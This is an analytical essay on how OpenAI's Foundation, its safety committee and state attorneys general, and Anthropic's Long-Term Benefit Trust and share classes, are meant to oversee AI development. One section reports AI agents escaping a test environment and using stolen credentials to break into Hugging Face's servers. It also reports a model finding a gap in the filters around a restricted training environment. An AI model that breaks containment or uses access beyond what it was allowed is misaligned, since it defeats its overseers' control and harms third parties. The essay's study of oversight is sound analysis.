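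### Why the state enforces a charity's purpose

A shareholder who thinks a director has been disloyal has money at stake and often a right to sue. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to act, so Delaware law makes the attorney general their representative. The Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California law gives its attorney general the main responsibility for supervising charitable assets held in the state.

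This gives the public someone who can act for it, but it also adds another agent. Bonta's office signed the memorandum on behalf of the people of California, whose interests differ somewhat from humanity's. The memorandum's first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble emphasizes jobs and tax revenue. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission, and the same notice before it agrees to move the headquarters elsewhere. Answering to several groups gives an elected official the same latitude it gives a firm.

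The attorneys general also know less than the company does. California relied "solely" on what OpenAI told it and on OpenAI's assurance that the information was true. The memorandum includes terms meant to narrow this gap. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The office can hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to review major transactions. OpenAI must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware's statute requires of public benefit corporations.

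Musk, an early donor, sued to enforce OpenAI's original purpose himself. The case went to trial in 2026, and the verdict in May went against him. It resolved his claims about OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins, but not whether the Foundation controls the company in practice or whether its directors will do their duty the next time profit and safety conflict. Musk's defeat did not weaken the states' position, because the attorneys general were not parties to the case and their conditions still apply.

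### One group of people, two boards

Formally, managers answer to the company's board, which answers to the Foundation's board, which is bound by the mission. But as Fried and Reiter point out, the Foundation appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman, the chief executive, was on both boards. For most purposes, the two boards therefore provided only one level of supervision.

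Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), arguing that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board tried to do so, but it is harder to refute as a description of the board since then. Aprill, quoted in Stokel-Walker, worries about people who serve on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

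A study of Danish companies gives some reason to think the overlap matters. Many large Danish businesses belong to foundations. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann, a co-author of the *Anatomy*, and the economist Steen Thomsen examined 113 foundation-owned companies over the years 2003 to 2008. They combined several measures of how separate each foundation was from its company's management, and found that companies with more separation performed better financially. They argue that foundation directors who stand back from the business come to act as "virtual owners", judging the managers by results instead of defending decisions they helped to make.

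The finding is a correlation, and better-run groups may have been more likely to separate their boards. It also concerns profit, which is not what worries OpenAI's critics. Still, the mechanism seems to apply to safety as well as profit. A director who approved a product launch as a member of the company's board is poorly placed to question it later on behalf of the Foundation.

The attorneys general asked for limited separation between the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company. Kolter must chair the safety committee and stay off the company's board, though he may attend its meetings and must receive everything its directors receive, along with any further safety information they get. At least one other Foundation director had to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. In September 2026, about seven weeks before that deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul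 Christiano to its board. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment satisfies Delaware's version of the condition. California's version requires a "current" Foundation director, which, read strictly, would mean someone who was already on the Foundation's board in October 2025.

Christiano was an unusual choice if OpenAI wanted a quiet committee. He helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback while working at OpenAI, left in 2021 and later worked on AI standards for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to make the risk acceptable, and that outsiders should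 judge developers by behavior they can verify.

His appointment and Kolter's are examples of trusteeship and come closer to the Danish ideal than the rest of the structure does. The drawback is that the two directors most removed from the business cannot vote on the company's budget, strategy or choice of chief executive. They can influence those decisions only through the Foundation's board, where the directors who serve on both boards can outvote them.

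Some smaller conditions rely heavily on the company to police itself. A majority of its directors must be independent, but its own board decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training to remind them that their duty is to the mission, and the company's chief compliance officer provides it with help from outside lawyers.

### What a 26% stake does

The Foundation controls the company but holds a 26% stake, so it bears about a quarter of any loss in the company's value. For a stake of that size, Bebchuk and colleagues' formula multiplies the controller's extra private benefit by 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8.

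Suppose that halting a model would cost the company $10 billion. The Foundation would bear $2.6 billion of the loss and the other shareholders $7.4 billion. If the Foundation cares only about its own money and its mission, it will halt the model whenever it values the gain to the mission at more than $2.6 billion. If that value is between $2.6 billion and $10 billion, the decision is wasteful under the formula, because the Foundation gains less than all the shareholders together lose.

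But the gain in this example is greater public safety, which is hard to call a private benefit. Whether the other shareholders' $7.4 billion loss is an agency cost depends on who the principal is. If the shareholders are the principals, the loss is an agency cost, because the Foundation has spent their money on something they did not choose. If the mission is the principal, a loyal agent would halt the model, and the agency cost would arise if the Foundation allowed the release of a dangerous model to protect its own $2.6 billion. The Foundation's stake gives it some sympathy with investors, but also means that caution costs it money.

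One of California's conditions gives the Foundation a private benefit of the ordinary kind. The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, models and research without charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement over what is reasonable. As a shareholder, the Foundation bears 26 cents of each dollar's worth of help it takes, and the other shareholders bear the rest. However, investors know about the arrangement, and the amounts are likely to be small compared with the company's other costs.

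The ratio could rise if OpenAI sells shares to the public. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential papers for a share offering but had not decided on the timing, and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Selling new shares would dilute the Foundation's stake but not change its power to appoint directors. If the stake fell to 20%, the multiplier would be 4. An offering would also bring in many small shareholders who, unlike Microsoft, could not threaten to withdraw anything that OpenAI needs.

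### The committee during the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's board formed the safety committee in May 2024, with Altman among its leaders (OpenAI 2024). That September it became independent, under Kolter, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee first faced hard tests in the summer of 2026.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, it said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had "critical" cyberattack abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would therefore slow Astra's development. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing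 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says it used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, at "great cost" and with delays to its research.

On September 20, an internal research model found a gap in the filters around a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that training resumed on October 1.

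It is unclear whether the safety committee had any part in these decisions. The August statement says the safety, security and research teams must stop suspicious activity, and does not mention the committee. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and the committee oversees those decisions. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe to release. But *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a story from the technology site TechCrunch carried by Ammon News, says the committee makes the final decision.

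These accounts are compatible if management makes the decision to go ahead and the committee can veto it. Astra came out in early September, so the committee evidently did not block it. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by then.

A committee that never visibly uses its veto may still be effective, because managers who expect a refusal will fix a problem before they ask, or it may be a formality. Outsiders cannot tell which, and OpenAI does not have to publish the committee's deliberations. The veto can also come too late. The committee's most explicit power is to halt a release, but in both July and September the danger came from models that OpenAI was still testing or training. California's memorandum extends the committee's oversight to "model development", so the committee could probably order a pause in training. But it would have to learn of the danger in time,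 and the people best placed to tell it work for the company.

### Three dismissals and the flow of information

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of those people. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

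OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the researchers had disclosed. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

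The researchers addressed their reply to the safety committee and two other internal oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that conduct the company had treated as normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, leaving their former colleagues "guessing where the line is". They denied leaking to the press and said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with a memo to staff and a public statement.

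Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this who was right. The company has legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that an attacker could use, and may reasonably dismiss employees who are careless with them. The researchers may also have followed every norm they knew of. Either way, their colleagues will have fewer conversations with evaluators if they cannot tell which ones are allowed, and METR, the attorneys general and the safety committee all depend on such conversations.

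The episode also complicates the *Harvard Law Review* chapter's account of employees as supporters of profit-seeking. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about pacing the development of frontier AI. In 2023 the staff had power because they acted together and another employer was ready to hire them. Three researchers dismissed one at a time have neither advantage, even if hundreds of colleagues agree with them.

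### Protection from outside the company

OpenAI's safety committee could already halt a release before the restructuring, and the commitments that two states secured preserve that power only at OpenAI. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI companies to have safety committees on their boards. Such a law would cover developers that are not controlled by a charity and therefore have no attorney general guarding their purpose. It would also answer part of Pargendler's complaint, because it would use corporate law itself to protect people who have no contract with the company. But OpenAI already has such a committee, and its record suggests that a useful law would have to do more than require one. The law would also have to say how members get information that management would prefer to keep, and when they must tell the public that they have used their powers or declined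 to.

The federal government has started with auditors instead. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, so the auditors may have to start before anyone has decided what they should check.

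Auditors are gatekeepers in Armour and colleagues' sense, and they are useful if their refusal to approve something has consequences. A financial auditor's refusal does, because a listed company needs audited accounts. An AI company that loses its auditor's approval under a voluntary accord may suffer only embarrassment. The auditor must also decide whether to offend the client that pays it, and it will need candid answers from engineers who may be reluctant to give them after what happened to METR's contact at OpenAI.

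## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, from 2023 to the stock market

OpenAI has guardians because it was founded as a charity, whereas Anthropic chose to have them. Anthropic had raised money from investors since 2021 and could have kept an ordinary board, but in 2023 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders, the right to elect some of its directors and eventually most of them. Because the Trust is not a charity and no attorney general oversees it, its designers had to decide who would check the trustees.

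### A different kind of stockholder

Anthropic justified the Trust by arguing that ordinary corporate law favors stockholders. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares, so a board has little reason to put anyone else first, even in a public benefit corporation. The general public also can't bargain with a company as customers, workers and suppliers can, and Anthropic expected AI to affect the public enormously before the law caught up. Anthropic did not use the *Anatomy*'s terms, but its argument concerns the third agency problem, defined broadly to include people who never dealt with the firm.

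Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that five trustees with no financial stake in the company would hold a special class of stock, Class T. The stock is worth almost nothing but carries the right to elect and remove directors. The number of directors the Trust could elect grew as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. Fried and Reiter trace it through the charter from one of five to three of five, and then to four of seven. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the Trust has had the right to elect four since February 2026.

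Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees may request any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse if, for example, complying would expose customers' secrets or take effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

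The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Fried and Reiter put the notice period for major transactions at five days. That gives the trustees time to contact the directors but to do little else, and the Trust has no power comparable to the OpenAI Foundation's veto over a sale.

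The Trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Those who can sue the trustees to enforce that purpose are the company they oversee and groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. The purpose is broad. It matches the balance that the company's own directors must strike, with the responsible development of AI as the stated public benefit. Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees never have to ignore investors' interests and could put them first every time. OpenAI's directors may not do that on questions of safety.

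### The failsafe

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct it, so it let a sufficiently large majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power. A figure of 85% has circulated, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor its lawyers' account gives a number.

Fried and Reiter consider this failsafe, or kill switch, the most important difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will avoid decisions that most investors would find unreasonable, and so will the directors they elect. Fried and Reiter accept that fear of dismissal also makes the trustees weaker guardians of the mission. But they do not expect investors to use the switch when humanity is actually at risk, because a large majority of investors is unlikely to oppose caution then,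 and those who did would fear public criticism or government intervention.

This is reasonable for a danger that everyone can see. But the Trust's directors might want to withhold a model that investors think is safe, with billions of dollars in sales at stake. The investors would think they were removing people who had misjudged the model's safety, not overriding safety themselves. The Trust exists for such disputes, and the failsafe could settle them in favor of the investors, who have money at risk.

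### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 and began trading on November 19. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's stock into five classes, and the public can buy only Class A. In the table, the general vote means the vote on matters that go to shareholders as a whole.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
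| A | Public investors; the co-founders also own some | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
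| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which new stock cannot dilute. Lichtenberg (2026) describes two limits on this power in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears if the number of founders still at the company stays below three for 90 days.

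The directors will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Companies once favored such staggered boards as a defense against hostile takeovers. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that Class T lapses or that someone not committed to its mission acquires the share. In either case, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

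### Trustees and directors

The trust has four trustees, and a fifth seat has been vacant since August. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair and the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a research organization, and Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The newest trustee is the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026) reported his appointment in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

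The board has seven seats. Two belong to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and chair, who are siblings and co-founders. In early October the other directors were Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The seventh seat, one of the Trust's, had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

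It is not certain who elected each director. In April, Fried and Reiter listed Daniela Amodei among the directors elected by the Trust. By October, loops concluded, partly by a process of elimination, that the Trust had elected Liddell, and it listed both Amodeis as elected by common stockholders. The seats may have been reassigned between those dates. If Fried and Reiter were right about April, the company's president then held a seat meant for someone who would supervise management.

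### Removing a director

If the trustees wanted to remove one of their directors, for example for letting management rush a dangerous model, they would first have to agree among themselves. Zinner reports that they appoint new trustees by majority vote. If the same rule applies to removing directors, three of the four trustees would have to be in favor. They probably would not have to prove misconduct. Fried and Reiter read the earlier charter as letting the Trust dismiss its directors with or without cause, though they warned that the unpublished trust agreement might restrict this. Anthropic wrote in the registration statement that the Trust "generally" has the power to elect and remove these directors, which leaves room for exceptions.

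The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee, which gives the committee some influence over the choice. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors on this committee but exempts "controlled companies". The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior manager, on the committee.

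The trustees would then need a replacement, and they may not be able to fill one of their four seats alone because it requires additional approval. With one seat empty, the Trust's directors hold three of six votes, and under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive could usually break a tie. If the trustees had dismissed a director before they had a successor, they would have given up their majority and strengthened the chief executive, whom they were trying to restrain. According to loops, they had already been without a majority for about five months after Kreps left.

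If the founders objected to the removal, the employees could also become involved. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees would presumably use their Class E votes.

That suggests a power to override the trustees survived the offering, but that different people now hold it. Earlier in October, loops had found no such power in the charter. Class T could become ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent, so any failsafe had to be in the trust agreement. In 2023, the lawyers had presented the failsafe as a protection for stockholders. After the offering, Amazon and Google have no general vote, and public investors cannot form a majority in that vote without the founders. If Mowshowitz is right, managers now need the support of their own staff, rather than outside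 investors, to overrule the trustees who supervise them.

A founder who wanted to overrule the Trust would have to persuade employees, who may care more about safety than investors do and might refuse. But in 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in numbers that would have met even a very high threshold. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter's concern about employees who own equity also applies here. Class E shares pay nothing, but an employee who holds other stock in the company would still lose money if the Trust delayed a profitable model.

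### The founders as managers and controllers

At Anthropic, the conflict between managers and owners overlaps with the conflict between controlling and minority owners, because the founders run the company and hold most of the general vote. Lichtenberg puts each of the seven founders' holdings at about 240 million shares. Anthropic placed another 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, in a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders therefore together owned just under 10% of the company before the offering and slightly less after it.

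For a 10% stake, the multiplier in Bebchuk and colleagues' formula is 9, so the founders would gain from a choice that brought them an extra $1 billion in private benefit even if it reduced Anthropic's total value by almost $9 billion. The benefit could be legitimate, such as the prestige of building a famous system first or the satisfaction of doing what they think is right.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, their combined stake will fall to about 2% and the multiplier will rise to 49, while their votes stay the same. This increase looks alarming because the formula counts money given to charity as money lost. A founder who cares what the charity can buy still has a reason to protect the share price. But the structure does not require this motive, because a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote.

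The formula also assumes that the controller makes the decision alone. The founders elect only three of seven directors, and when the board is full, the Trust's four directors can outvote those three. This is an important protection for other shareholders, though the Trust was not set up mainly for them. The protection depends on the founders and employees not overruling the Trust.

### What public shareholders can do

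Class A shareholders can sell their shares, but this cannot lead to a takeover, because nobody can gain control of Anthropic by buying its public shares. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that these shareholders generally cannot affect any result "regardless of how they vote". They would have a say, however, if the founders were deadlocked, because the Class F share would then follow their votes.

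Investors accepted these terms and have often done well under similar ones. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies listing with more than one class of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points. This would not surprise Goshen and Squire. But founders with the most promising companies can most easily insist on keeping their votes, so the better returns may come from the companies themselves rather than the share structure. The figures also don't measure effects on people outside the company.

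The largest outside owners have other ways to exert pressure. Amazon held 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft all bought Class N shares in a private sale alongside the offering, and they supply chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner finds no proof that a supplier has used these rights to influence the company. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, and its influence came more from its servers than from its shares. Anthropic has several suppliers, which should make it harder for any one of them to gain similar influence.

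### Trustees with nothing to gain

The trustees have no cash-flow rights, so the formula sets no limit on them and the design relies on trusteeship. That works only if they have nothing else to gain. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the Trust in January 2026. In August he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reports. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. But a trustee who might later want to work for the company has a financial interest in staying on good terms with its managers, even without owning shares. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce that temptation but would also deter some good candidates.

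Another concern is that the company selected the people who would oversee it. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Four of the original five have since left, and the trustees chose the replacements. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because each group of trustees chooses the next after consulting the company. A founder can affect an appointment without controlling it if the trustees want someone who will work well with management.

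Mowshowitz has a different worry, that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The first trustees included Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the current four made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic still lists it among the trustees' areas of expertise. In their defense, the trustees' main task is to choose directors, and Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. People from other fields may also bring the distance from developers that Tallarita recommends. But the trustees need to know when a director is failing on safety. If none of them can assess the technical evidence, they will depend on the company or outside advisers to explain it.

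The secrecy of the trust agreement makes the other objections harder to answer. loops called on Anthropic to publish it, together with a voting agreement that might oblige the Trust to choose directors in a certain way. The lawyers' article and the registration statement describe the Trust's broad design, but not the exact conditions for overruling the trustees, which determine how much independence they have. Some of the company's information should stay private, such as its security weaknesses, but that doesn't apply to the rules for dismissing a trustee or changing the Trust.

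### Under pressure from the market

The Trust's most visible acts so far have been appointments, such as Narasimhan's in April 2026. Kahn writes that trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions. Because that advice is private, outsiders have little to judge. As with OpenAI's safety committee, the absence of public clashes could mean either that the trustees are succeeding or that they are deferring to the company's leaders.

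It is also unclear who would make the most important decision, whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Frazier found no explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board make it. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, so the Trust's directors could examine such a release if the question reached them. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, responded to the filing by arguing that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery".

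Before ringing the opening bell at Nasdaq, Dario Amodei said that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposed that investors apply a harder test by asking whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target.

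Anthropic has some financial room for now. Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, while about $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the twelve months after September. But its commitments over a longer period total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic orders computing capacity well before it expects to use it, so a long pause could leave it paying for machines while the model meant to cover those payments is still unapproved.
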